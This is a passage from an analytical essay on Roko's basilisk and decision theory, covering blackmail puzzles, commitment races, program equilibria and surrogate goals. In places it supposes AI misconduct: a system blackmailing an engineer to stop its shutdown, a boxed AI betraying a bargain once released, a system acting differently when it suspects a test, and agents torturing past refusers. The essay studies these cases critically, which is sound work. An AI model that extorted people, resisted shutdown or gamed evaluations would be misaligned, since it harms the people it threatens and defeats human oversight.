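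The system would do best to make itself refuse to pay. The researcher could then tell from the original code that the system would make this change, and he would not release the virus. But a CDT system leaves itself unchanged. It reasons that its choice cannot affect the separate copy the researcher is studying, and that if the virus arrives, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If it is sure that the copy would not make the change, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid being changed.

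Roko's case resembles this one with the roles reversed. In both, someone makes a prediction before the AI system has a chance to change itself, and a CDT system treats that prediction as settled. This defect lets the researcher rob the system, but it also makes the system harmless to people in its past. Repairing the defect removes the simplest reason to think the donor is safe, but it does not follow that the repaired agent would punish her.

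The repair requires both ideas behind updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that chooses whole policies but judges them only by their causal effects still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it does not treat the researcher's copy of it as sharing its decision. Presumably the same limit applies to making threats. None of such an agent's policies would have any causal effect on the donor, so it would not carry out the threat against her.

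### Commitment without an act of committing

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls what agents gain from this kind of reasoning "costless commitment". When an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) faces an accurate predictor, it does what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, even if it never had a chance to make the commitment.

His example is a traveler stranded in a desert. A driver offers him a lift in return for $1,000 when they reach town, but the driver can tell with 70% accuracy whether he will pay, and leaves him behind if he seems to be lying. The traveler counts being left behind as a loss of $1,000,000. A CDT traveler would not pay once he was safe, so his expected loss is $700,000. An FDT traveler would pay, and his expected loss is $300,700.

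Topper also simulated a population of 10,000 agents that played prisoner's dilemmas, with the more successful agents multiplying. The FDT agents came to dominate once players could identify each other's type with about 65% accuracy. Below that accuracy, the FDT agents defected like everyone else and had no advantage.

These results are a reason to expect agents that keep commitments they never formally made to do well where others can partly read their intentions, but they are much weaker evidence about Roko's agent. The driver can study the traveler's face in person, and both of Topper's examples involve cooperation, where following through benefits the other party. The first superintelligence also need not come from a population in which such agents have had many generations to outcompete others.

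### When the policy is supposed to have been chosen

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses its policy as if it had not yet seen what the boxes contain. The corresponding earlier standpoint is much less clear for a superintelligence deciding whether to punish people who lived before it.

An agent that chooses its policy when it is switched on may already know that the donor refused, because AI systems learn a great deal from human records before they act on anything. If it knows this, none of the policies it compares will change her refusal, and punishing her will look like a loss of 5 with no gain. To have a reason to follow through, it must choose its policy without using its knowledge of what she did.

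Casper describes updateless agents as making the choices that their past selves would have agreed to commit to. But the agent had no past self when the donor made her decision. One can imagine a past self with the agent's goals and the knowledge available in 2010, but somebody has to choose that date, and there is no obvious limit on how early it could be. If the date were 1800, the agent might have to keep bargains with people who could have been born but never were, even when doing so set back its goals.

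Choosing a policy from an earlier standpoint lets the agent influence more people's choices, but it also makes the agent accept more real losses for the sake of possibilities it knows did not happen. The rule that the agent should choose from an earlier standpoint does not specify how much of its knowledge to set aside, so its designers or its training would have to determine that. Defenders of the threat need an agent that sets aside exactly the knowledge that makes the threat pointless, and they seldom explain why anyone would build such an agent.

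Even an agent that judges policies from an early standpoint has reason to punish only if punishing looks like the best policy from there, which depends on how the targets would respond.

### The objection from benevolence

Yudkowsky's objection that torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values does not depend on decision theory. Roko answered that an agent concerned only with total welfare would accept an unjust policy if it prevented more harm than it caused.

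This answer works only if the agent evaluates the policy in advance. Once the donor has refused, hurting her adds suffering and saves nobody. A selfish agent would lose only 5 by punishing her, but a benevolent one would also count her pain as a loss, so its policy would be worthwhile only if it persuaded a larger share of would-be refusers to donate. Roko's argument therefore requires an agent that adds up welfare but ignores the fact that punishment can no longer produce the welfare it hoped to gain.

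An agent like this is in much the same position as the leader in Kavka's paradox. It would benefit from intending to punish but would have conclusive reasons not to punish. If Kavka is right, it could not form the intention while remaining rational and good. A defender might say that punishing would be immoral but still rational. Lewis gives a reason to doubt that this could be true of a benevolent agent. He argues that what is instrumentally right and what is morally right are the same when an agent has morally good ends and enough is at stake.

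Kavka's reason for thinking that the leader may form the intention also fits Roko's case badly. He restricted his argument to threats that prevent serious injustice, and he thought it highly questionable to do one person a serious injustice just to benefit others. Unlike a nation that launches a nuclear attack, a donor who spends her money on herself is not committing an enormous crime.

Another difficulty for Roko's agent is that its makers could choose a different design. People who set out to build a benevolent agent would presumably do so if they found that theirs would torture their own donors. They would also know far more about the agent than the donors do, so they should be able to predict and avoid any policy that the donors can predict well enough to fear.

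This could easily make the policy a bad one for the agent. In the example with 1,000 people, the policy was worth 6,000 to the agent. If existing at all is worth 1,000,000 on the same scale, the policy does the agent more harm than good if it lowers the agent's chance of being built by more than 0.6 percentage points.

The reply is weaker if the builders are themselves frightened and expect someone else to build the agent otherwise. The objection from benevolence also does not apply to the selfish version of the agent, which has no concern for the people it hurts.

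### What training teaches an AI system

Casper asks which decision theory an AI system would learn from its training. In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and adjusts its behavior to get more of them. Most standard methods credit an action only with rewards that arrive with it or after it. A system trained this way learns to judge each action by what follows it, so Casper expects it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when it can see the money in them. At step 3 of the extortion game, it would not carry out the threat against the donor.

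Casper thinks that a different method, which gives each action credit for all the rewards in an episode, including earlier ones, would push a system towards choosing whole policies. He also thinks that a system that learns only from what actually happened will lean towards evidential decision theory (EDT), while one that also learns from what would have happened otherwise will lean towards CDT.

This argument is about learning rules, and Casper does not test it on trained systems. But it suggests that a system is unlikely to learn by accident to punish people for past decisions. Even the whole-episode method counts rewards only from the start of the episode. People who decided before the system existed cannot make its training rewards depend on what it later does to them, so training would give it no practice in influencing them. It could still learn to carry out threats against opponents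 who predict its behavior during training, and then apply that behavior more widely.

If an AI system used blackmail in a test, for example by threatening to publish an engineer's private emails unless he cancelled its shutdown, that would also reveal little about whether it would carry out the threat. A CDT agent would have an ordinary reason to send the message, because the engineer can read it and act on it. Testers would need to see what the system did after he had refused and nothing could stop the shutdown, when publishing the emails would no longer gain it anything.

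### What would settle the question

Greater intelligence may not lead every agent to the same decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT system would improve itself in many ways without ever treating its choices as linked to predictions made before it could change. If they are right, a superintelligence's attitude to people in its past depends heavily on the reasoning it starts with. Predicting that attitude would require knowing how its makers designed or trained it, and which of its knowledge it sets aside when it chooses a policy. Neither fact follows from a general argument about rational agents. Casper points out that a system may not follow a single decision theory everywhere, so its behavior in ordinary bargaining might be a poor guide to how it would treat people in its past.

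Once a sufficiently capable system exists, experimenters could put it in the position of the agent at step 3, with a person who has already refused, a small cost for punishing, and no one else whom the punishment could influence. If it reliably let the person go, it would be acting as CDT and EDT recommend. If it punished the person, experimenters could check whether it also punished people who had been unable to predict its policy. An agent that punished only to influence people would spare them, while a vengeful one would not. However, a system that suspected a test might behave differently in order to influence the experimenters.

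## The view that refusing in advance removes the reason to threaten

The donor may also be safe if she would refuse whether or not the agent would punish her, even if the agent is the kind that follows through. It may then have no reason to punish her, just as Bob had no reason to punish an Alice who would refuse either way.

The general claim is that a threatener who can predict its target gains nothing by threatening someone who will refuse. It foresees the refusal and never makes the threat, so the target loses nothing by being someone who refuses. Roko's argument treats the agent's policy as fixed and has the target adapt to it, but on this view the target's policy can be fixed instead, so that the agent has to adapt.

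### A blackmailer who has read the code

Soares and Fallenstein examine the claim using a problem they call Counterfactual Blackmail. It resembles their Retro Blackmail, except that the AI system cannot rewrite itself after its code is stolen. The researcher can predict perfectly from the code what the system will do. As before, his virus would cost him and the system at least $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is quite sure the system will pay.

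A system that follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the code, so he releases the virus and collects the $100 million. If the system would have refused, he would have seen that too and not released the virus, and the system would have lost nothing.

CDT gives the same verdict if the choice is made early enough. Before the researcher gets the code, a CDT system would pay for a way to bind itself to refuse, and a programmer who follows CDT would build a system that refuses. Once the researcher has the code, CDT recommends paying if threatened.

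The refusal has to be genuine, because the researcher reads a system's code and ignores its announcements. If the system promised never to pay but would give in when the virus arrived, he would treat it as one that pays.

Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor, but the calculation extends to a fallible one. Suppose the researcher misreads the system with probability e, whether it is a payer or a refuser. He then attacks a payer with probability 1 − e, for an average loss of 100(1 − e) million dollars, and a refuser with probability e, for an average loss of 150e million dollars. Refusing is the better policy if 150e < 100(1 − e), or e < 40%.

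Other threats leave less room for error. If giving in costs D and the threatened harm is H, refusing is better when e is below D/(D + H). In the extortion game, giving in costs the donor 10 and the punishment costs her 100, so refusing is better only if the agent misjudges people like her less than about 9% of the time. If the punishment is 10,000, the limit falls to 0.1%. Refusing therefore offers the least protection against the worst threats, unless the threatener judges people extremely accurately.

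How common refusers are also matters. The researcher gains 100 if the system pays and loses 150 if it doesn't, so attacking is profitable on average only if he is more than 60% sure of payment. If he couldn't read code at all, he would have to go by what such systems usually do, and if more than 60% of them paid, he would attack them all, including any system that would refuse. Refusing in advance therefore protects someone only to the extent that the threatener can tell them apart from people who would give in.

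### Refusing with the letter in hand

In Mechanical Blackmail, a harsher version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she has no further decision to make about carrying out the threat. She predicts her victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. The victim is sent a letter when the program starts.

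An agent that follows CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) refuses, even with the letter in its hand. It compares two possibilities:

- Its decision procedure gives "pay" in response to a letter. The blackmailer will have foreseen this and started the program, so the agent loses $1,000.
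- Its decision procedure gives "refuse". The blackmailer will have foreseen this too and left the agent alone, so it loses nothing.

Oddly, the agent does not rule out the second possibility when it receives the letter. MacDermott and colleagues trace this to updatelessness, which they define as evaluating a decision rule without conditioning on what one has observed. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. They add that a version of CDT that chooses whole policies would also refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail. An agent can therefore refuse an ordinary blackmailer without relying on the more contentious idea that it and a model of it share one decision.

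A perfect blackmailer never sends the FDT agent a letter, but one who makes mistakes occasionally will. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she always threatens payers and threatens refusers by mistake 0.09% of the time. A payer then loses $1,000 for certain, while a refuser loses $900 on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving a letter it knows was sent by mistake. It does not refuse in every case, however, and pays if the error rate rises above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which it would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

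### The objection that the threat has already arrived

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on the FDT paper, Schwarz calls the theory's advice in such cases insane. He imagines a man with a secret that would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet in return for a single payment of $1. She predicts her victims' responses extremely reliably, though not infallibly. The man is certain that he will never be in this position again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks he should obviously pay, because he has already been threatened and can't benefit from the fact that refusers receive fewer threats.

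FDT would give the advice Schwarz objects to only in extraordinary circumstances. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the arithmetic of Mechanical Blackmail, an FDT agent refuses to hand over $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens refusers less than once in a million times. It would pay any human blackmailer. But Schwarz objects to the principle, and a defender of FDT has to grant that it is sometimes rational to choose ruin over paying $1.

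The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see that the left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there only because she expected you to take the right box, and she makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* quotes the case and tries to answer it.

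Bomb isn't a case of extortion, but it shares the feature that troubles Schwarz, which is that someone who can see exactly what will happen chooses the worse outcome. *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* replies that people with a policy of taking the left box burn only once in a trillion trillion times and save $100 otherwise. By that reasoning, taking the left box is right for anyone who values their life at less than $100 trillion trillion.

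Schwarz agrees with FDT's defenders that known refusers face less blackmail, and that on a population average selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents. But he thinks the right test is how agents do across a wide range of problems, regardless of how they came to face them, and among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do better. A commenter on his post replied that threatened refusers are impossible if the predictor is perfect and rare if the predictor is imperfect. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

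Measuring how a policy fares can also lead to strange results. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have existed, so FDT tells him to have them. He ends up worse off than a CDT agent in his position. *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* counts this as a win for FDT because the FDT agents exist and the CDT agents do not. Schwarz objects that the man is evaluating what FDT recommends to everyone who uses it, when he controls only his own choice.

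Refusing extortion does not depend on that feature of FDT, because a blackmailer cares about what this particular victim will do. Schwarz himself describes how a CDT agent could also become a refuser, by having enough pride or spite that it would rather see both parties ruined than give in. Blackmailers would avoid it as they would avoid an FDT agent. In the extortion game, if giving in felt to the target like an additional loss of more than 90, she would refuse even if she were certain of punishment.

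The dispute over FDT continues. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended the theory in a leading philosophy journal, while *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and suggests reading FDT as a theory of commitment. That reading suits extortion well, because a threatener responds to what its target will do, regardless of whether philosophers would call the target's refusal rational.

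### Why the donor's case is different

Schwarz's objection is much weaker when applied to the donor. The victim of Mechanical Blackmail must disregard a letter he can see in order to refuse, whereas the donor has observed no threat and has only concluded that a future agent would punish her. If the agent fits its policy to each person, that conclusion must take account of how she would respond to it. If she would refuse even after concluding that the agent punishes refusers, punishing her would gain the agent nothing, so her conclusion was probably wrong.

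This reasoning could fail in two ways. The agent might punish people regardless of how they respond, which the next section discusses. It might also apply a single policy to everyone, so any one person's response would hardly affect it. With the payoffs of the extortion game, the agent does best to punish refusers if more than about 9% of the people who would otherwise keep their money give in. Someone who firmly refuses could therefore still be punished because a tenth of the others would give in.

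### A message that only looks like a threat

An agent that wants to resist extortion also has to recognize it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case called Evidential Blackmail in which nobody threatens to do any harm. An AI system owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. He also predicts, perfectly, whether the system would pay him $100 million if he sent it a certain message. He sends the message if exactly one of the following is true:

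- There is no scandal, and the system will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the system will not pay.

In the message, the sender explains the procedure and asks for the money. A system that follows EDT pays. It reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But the scandal has either happened or not, and the payment can't change that.

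A system that always pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. It loses an average of $99.6 million to the researcher and $0.6 million to scandals, or $100.2 million in total. A system that always refuses loses only the $0.6 million. It gets the message only when the scandal is real, so the message is always bad news, but refusing did nothing to cause the scandal.

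Yudkowsky and Soares tell the same story about a homeowner who may have termites, and call it XOR Blackmail (in logic, "xor" means "exactly one of two"). They point out that the EDT agent pays even if it understands its own reasoning perfectly. CDT does well here because under CDT only the effects of paying matter.

With a perfect predictor, the results are as follows:

| Problem | Average loss of a payer | Average loss of a refuser | Theories that pay |
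|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $0 | CDT, EDT |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $0 | CDT, EDT |
| Evidential Blackmail | $100.2 million | $0.6 million | EDT |

Evidential Blackmail is not extortion by the definition used here, because the danger exists whether or not the researcher says anything. A frightened donor could still make the same mistake by giving money to reassure herself that she is not the sort of person the agent will hurt. If the agent's treatment of her does not depend on whether she gives, the gift reassures her without making her any safer.

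### Demands that are partly fair

Flat refusal works badly when both sides could gain from a deal but disagree about how to share the gains. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, suggests a more gradual rule. In the game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

A responder who follows CDT accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers her $1. If she instead rejected everything below $5, proposers who could predict this would have a reason to offer $5. But people's ideas of fairness vary, and if a proposer sincerely thought $4.99 was fair and offered that, both would get nothing.

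Yudkowsky's rule is to accept any offer that seems fair and to accept worse ones only some of the time, so that the proposer does slightly worse on average than if he had made a fair offer. Suppose he and a responder are splitting $10, $5 each is fair, and he demands $6. If she accepted with a probability of 5/6, he would expect 6 × 5/6 = $5, the same as from an even split, so she accepts slightly less often. At 83%, he expects $4.98 and she expects $3.32. If he demands $9, she accepts about 55% of the time. He can't gain on average by demanding more than the fair share, and she still gets something from most unfair offers.

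People already follow something like this rule. In one set of experiments that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $5 out of $10 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%. A proposer facing them would expect $4.80 from an even split, $4.74 from offering $4 and only $1.80 from offering $1. Responders reject low offers more often than the rule requires. They are also far more likely to accept $2 when they know that the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more, so they seem to be reacting to the proposer's choice and not just to the amount.

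Pure extortion has no surplus to share, so the fair demand is zero. But the same method can show how often a target could give in without making the threat worthwhile. In the extortion game, the agent's policy breaks even at 1/11, so the agent would do better to leave the target alone if her probability of complying were any lower. A system threatened by the researcher with the virus could give in nearly 60% of the time. These limits assume that the threatener always carries out its threat when the target refuses. If it could drop a failed threat without losing anything, any chance of compliance would make threatening worthwhile, though a target who could predict the threatener accurately would know that it was bluffing.

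Under the rule, some deals that would have benefited both players fall through. Yudkowsky proposed it in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can avoid all such waste without giving other players a reason to lie about what they want. He says that nobody has derived a solution formally from a theory of rational choice. The rule takes each player's idea of fairness as given and makes it unprofitable to exaggerate.

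### Threats that backfire

The arguments so far require that the target refuses to give in to threats and that the threatener knows this. A simpler argument requires only that some people respond to a threat by fighting back. Roko advised against building the agent he described, and its targets can still follow that advice. People who expect it to torture them can campaign for a ban, leave the field, or persuade others not to fund the work. A threat meant to hasten the agent's arrival could therefore delay it.

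It would not take many opponents to cancel the agent's gain from the policy. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, the policy persuaded 200 of them to help, and the agent came out 6,000 ahead after punishing the other 800. Suppose some of those 800 not only keep their money but also work against the agent, and each of these opponents sets it back by 50, as much as each helper brings it forward. If 120 people become opponents, the agent gains nothing from the policy. If each opponent does twice as much harm as a helper does good, 60 are enough.

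Opponents may well have that much influence. The people most likely to foresee the agent already think about how to build it safely, and they are hard to replace. A donor who gives more out of fear adds some money to a project, while a respected researcher who concludes that the project will produce a torturer might stop it altogether. The threat would also give people it never targeted a reason to oppose the project, since few governments would want a machine that tortures their citizens.

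However, opposing the agent is not in a target's narrow self-interest. If she pays and the agent keeps its word, she removes her own risk of punishment. If she campaigns against it at the same cost of 10, she has to reduce that risk by more than 10 percentage points to come out ahead, and hardly anyone could do that alone. Most of the benefit goes to other people. A population of purely selfish targets might therefore produce some payers, many people who do nothing, and almost no opponents.

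Real people often join campaigns out of anger or concern for others, even when they can't expect to decide the outcome, so this weakness probably doesn't defeat the argument. The argument is much weaker if people think somebody will build the agent whatever they do. An agent could also reserve its worst punishments for active opponents, which would scare some of them into silence but give the rest a better reason to carry on.

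### Telling extortion from trade

A sensible target wants to refuse extortion but accept trades. She needs some way to tell them apart, because most ordinary trade also involves a demand that comes with an unpleasant alternative.

Sometimes an agent can decide whether to pay just by comparing policies. In Topper's desert example, the driver leaves behind anyone who looks unlikely to pay, so the traveler does better if he is the kind of person who pays. The victim of Mechanical Blackmail does better as someone who refuses, because the blackmailer doesn't target people who would refuse. An FDT agent can therefore pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer without deciding which of them is an extortionist, as long as it knows how each treats people who would refuse.

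A second driver likes company and would give the traveler a lift for nothing, but he has noticed that stranded people will promise $1,000 if he pretends to be about to leave. If he could see that a traveler would never pay, he would give the lift anyway. The right policy is to pay the first driver and refuse the second, but both say and do the same things. To tell them apart, the traveler has to know what each would have done with no hope of being paid. That baseline determines whether a demand is a trade or a threat, and people seldom get to observe it.

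A threatener also has a reason to disguise its baseline. Yudkowsky considers a robot whose code makes it reject any share below $9 out of $10. If the robot were part of the landscape, it would make sense to give it $9 and keep the remaining dollar, just as it makes sense to harvest a field even if it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But if people always gave in to simple robots, anyone who could rewrite himself would become one. Yudkowsky therefore recommends always giving in only to natural obstacles, and giving in at most 55% of the time to a robot that somebody designed.

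His test depends on why the robot is stubborn, and the answer can be unclear even to someone who knows its whole history. Suppose an animal species evolved to fight to the death over food because its ancestors' rivals usually backed down. Nobody designed the species to be stubborn, but it is stubborn only because stubbornness won its ancestors food. It is hard to say whether a newcomer should treat such an animal as a fact of nature, like the weather, or as a blackmailer.

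No agreed formal definition settles such cases, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a related gap in their own theory. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, meaning roughly one in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. The restriction is reasonable, because some problems would defeat any theory. When a critic in *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong* imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, a reader replied that one can invent a world like that for any theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal criterion of fairness either. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who acts just as an FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on behavior, yet the game seems rigged against FDT.

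The donor faces this difficulty if the agent she fears is the kind that would harm everyone except its early supporters. Its terms are closer to the first driver's, so a policy of refusing extortion does not require her to reject them. She would have to judge them as a bargain, starting with whether the agent would keep its side once it had everything it wanted from her.

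## The view that refusal may not be enough

Some researchers reject Roko's argument but still regard extortion between advanced agents as an unsolved problem. They agree that a threatener who foresees a refusal gains nothing by making the threat. But if the target gains by committing to refusal before the threatener chooses its policy, the threatener likewise gains by committing to punishment first. The case for refusing in advance doesn't establish which of them commits first.

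### A race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, traces the difficulty to agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, even incentives meant to exploit them.

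Two agents like this end up in a commitment race, in which each tries to bind itself before the other does:

1. A target who will certainly refuse is not worth threatening, so she gains by committing to refuse.
2. Her commitment works only on a threatener that looks at her policy and adapts to it. The threatener can therefore gain by committing to punish refusers whatever her policy is.
3. If she learns of that commitment before making her own, she does best to give in.
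4. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

An agent that stops to think may find that the other has already committed, so each has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Both would do better if both thought for longer. Which agent commits first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that comes into existence a century later can still be first if the earlier agent worked out the later one's policy before choosing.

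With the payoffs of the extortion game, the choice between policies looks like this:

| | Target gives in to punishers | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent punishes every refuser | Agent +50, target −10 | Agent −5, target −100 |
| Agent never punishes | Agent 0, target 0 | Agent 0, target 0 |

The game has the same two Nash equilibria as before. In one, the agent punishes refusers and the target gives in. In the other, the target always refuses and the agent never punishes.

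Backward induction selected the peaceful pair of strategies because the agent could reconsider after a refusal. Here the agent must follow its policy even if the target refuses. If the agent commits first and the target sees this, she gives in, but if she commits first and the agent sees this, it leaves her alone.

When both sides choose at once, a standard tie-breaking rule favors extortion. Game theorists often rule out a policy that can do worse than an alternative but never better, and refusing is such a policy. The target does equally well with either policy against an agent that never punishes, but against one that punishes, her payoff is 90 lower if she refuses. The advantage of refusing is that it may change the agent's policy, which a table cannot show if it takes each side's policy as given.

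The worst outcome occurs when the agent has committed to punish and the target has committed to refuse. Both could make these commitments by sensible reasoning. Suppose the agent believes that one target in five gives in. Committing to punish refusers is then worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6 to it on average, so it commits. The target believes there is a 95% chance that the agent will notice her refusal and leave her alone. She then expects to lose 5 on average by refusing and 10 by giving in, so she commits too. In the remaining 5% of cases, the agent punishes her, and it loses 5 while she loses 100.

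Neither side needs to intend extortion. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose A and B can each get at most 100, and B can get the full 100 if A takes no more than 50. Beyond that, each extra unit for A reduces B's share by two. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If A has committed to getting 67 and B to getting 100, no division satisfies both, and each sees the other as a bully that it must punish.

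People seldom get locked into wars like this, but Kokotajlo doubts that their rarity is much comfort. An AI system could make a lifelong commitment by changing its code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe than a human's. The system might also be harder to retaliate against than a human bully. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

### Programs that read each other

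Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 idea of a program equilibrium makes it possible to check whether agents could avoid the race by reading each other's code. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) gives the classic example of a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither would gain by switching to another. The players can follow causal decision theory (CDT), because each program affects the other causally, by being read.

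But many other outcomes are stable too. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes results showing that players can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the extortion game, the agent can guarantee itself 0 by never punishing, and the target can guarantee herself −10 by paying, assuming that payment always protects her.

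Extortion meets both conditions. The agent submits a program that punishes refusal unless the target's program is the one the agent expects, and the target's program pays if it faces exactly that program and refuses otherwise. The agent would lose the payment by switching programs, and the target would get −10 at best. A similar pair of programs could have the target pay 30% of the time and never be punished, for average payoffs of 15 to the agent and −3 to the target. The peaceful outcome is also stable. Agents that can read each other's code can therefore cooperate, but they can also end up in extortion, and the theory doesn't determine which will happen.

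### Whether sensible agents would race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to a counterpart who seems committed. In the ultimatum game, he would accept an unfair demand just rarely enough to make it unprofitable, no matter how early the other player had committed to it. Committing first would therefore gain that player nothing. Kokotajlo agreed that a properly rational agent would probably cope with these races, but he was not confident that people would build such AI systems.

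DiGiovanni argues that the reply assumes too much even about highly capable agents. It works if nearly all of them adopt the same fair policy, or if the other agent adapts its policy to yours. But an agent following the fair policy deliberately doesn't adapt to the other side, because adapting would make it exploitable. The other side may have reasoned the same way and committed to a larger demand before learning anything about that agent.

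Sharing a decision theory would not be enough to make the agents agree. Two agents that both try to follow updateless decision theory (UDT) could still start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet, or use different shortcuts to estimate what the theory recommends. Each would ignore what it knew about the other's demand so as not to weaken its own position. They would in effect be back to choosing at the same time, and each would demand more if it expected the other to yield. DiGiovanni accepts that an updateless agent could avoid foolish commitments, such as one made in ignorance of a rival idea of fairness, but he does not think it could avoid a gamble that looked good given what it was willing to consider.

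A threatener could also attack the fair policy by trying to shift people's idea of fairness in its favor. Instead of just demanding $6 out of $10, it could punish anyone who thinks that $5 is fair. Yudkowsky would refuse that as well, and the threatener would gain nothing from him. However, it might have committed itself to the punishment because it expected to meet people who would give in more easily.

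Yudkowsky's reply is more convincing for pure extortion than for bargaining over a surplus. Honest negotiators can disagree about how to divide a gain, but they don't need an elaborate theory of fairness to see that a demand backed only by torture deserves nothing. If threateners expect almost everyone to refuse for this reason, they have little reason to commit to punishing people who do. This makes a race less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some threateners may have different expectations. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to treating this as a consequence of their being smart.

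Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He said that he and others had all got stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky likewise acknowledged that he could describe properties a solution should have but could not derive one from first principles.

### Safe from extortion, but not safe

Even if refusal worked perfectly and no future agent ever had a reason to extort anyone, such an agent might still treat people badly. Soares makes this point against the hope that an AI system using functional decision theory (FDT) would leave humanity a share of the universe out of a cooperative spirit. An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's choice depends on the agent's. If someone has filled the box regardless of what the agent will choose, it takes both boxes. It would also defect in a prisoner's dilemma against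 a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, because nothing it did would change what the rock does.

People may look much like that rock. Suppose someone has a powerful AI system locked in a box and will release it in return for half the universe. She cannot fully understand its code, but it seems trustworthy, so she gives it a 50% chance of keeping its word. Releasing it is then worth a quarter of the universe to her on average, so she lets it out. She would also release a treacherous system that looked the same to her, and it would keep the whole universe. The system has a reason to keep the bargain only if her decision depends on whether it actually would.

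A donor who pays a future agent for protection has the same problem. If she can't tell an agent that would honor the bargain from one that wouldn't, she will pay either kind, so the agent loses nothing by breaking the bargain.

Refusing extortion also does nothing to stop an agent that wants people's land or atoms. People could not easily deter the agent with threats of their own, such as promising to create copies of it later and make the copies suffer if it behaved badly. That would also be extortion, and Soares expects such an agent to refuse to give in.

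### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Even if nobody can guarantee that threats will stop, it may be possible to make them less destructive when they fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls it a surrogate goal. An agent adopts a new goal so that others will threaten that goal instead of the things it already values. In Baumann's example, the agent comes to care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead.

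*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more ordinary case. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob instructs the AI agent that handles such matters for him to treat a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would a threat to buy the advertisements.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and gain Alice $300, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in 60% of the time. The average results are as follows:

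| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's loss from giving in | 0.6 × $300 = $180 | $180 |
| Bob's loss from failed threats | 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 | $0 |
| Alice's gain | 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140 | $140 |

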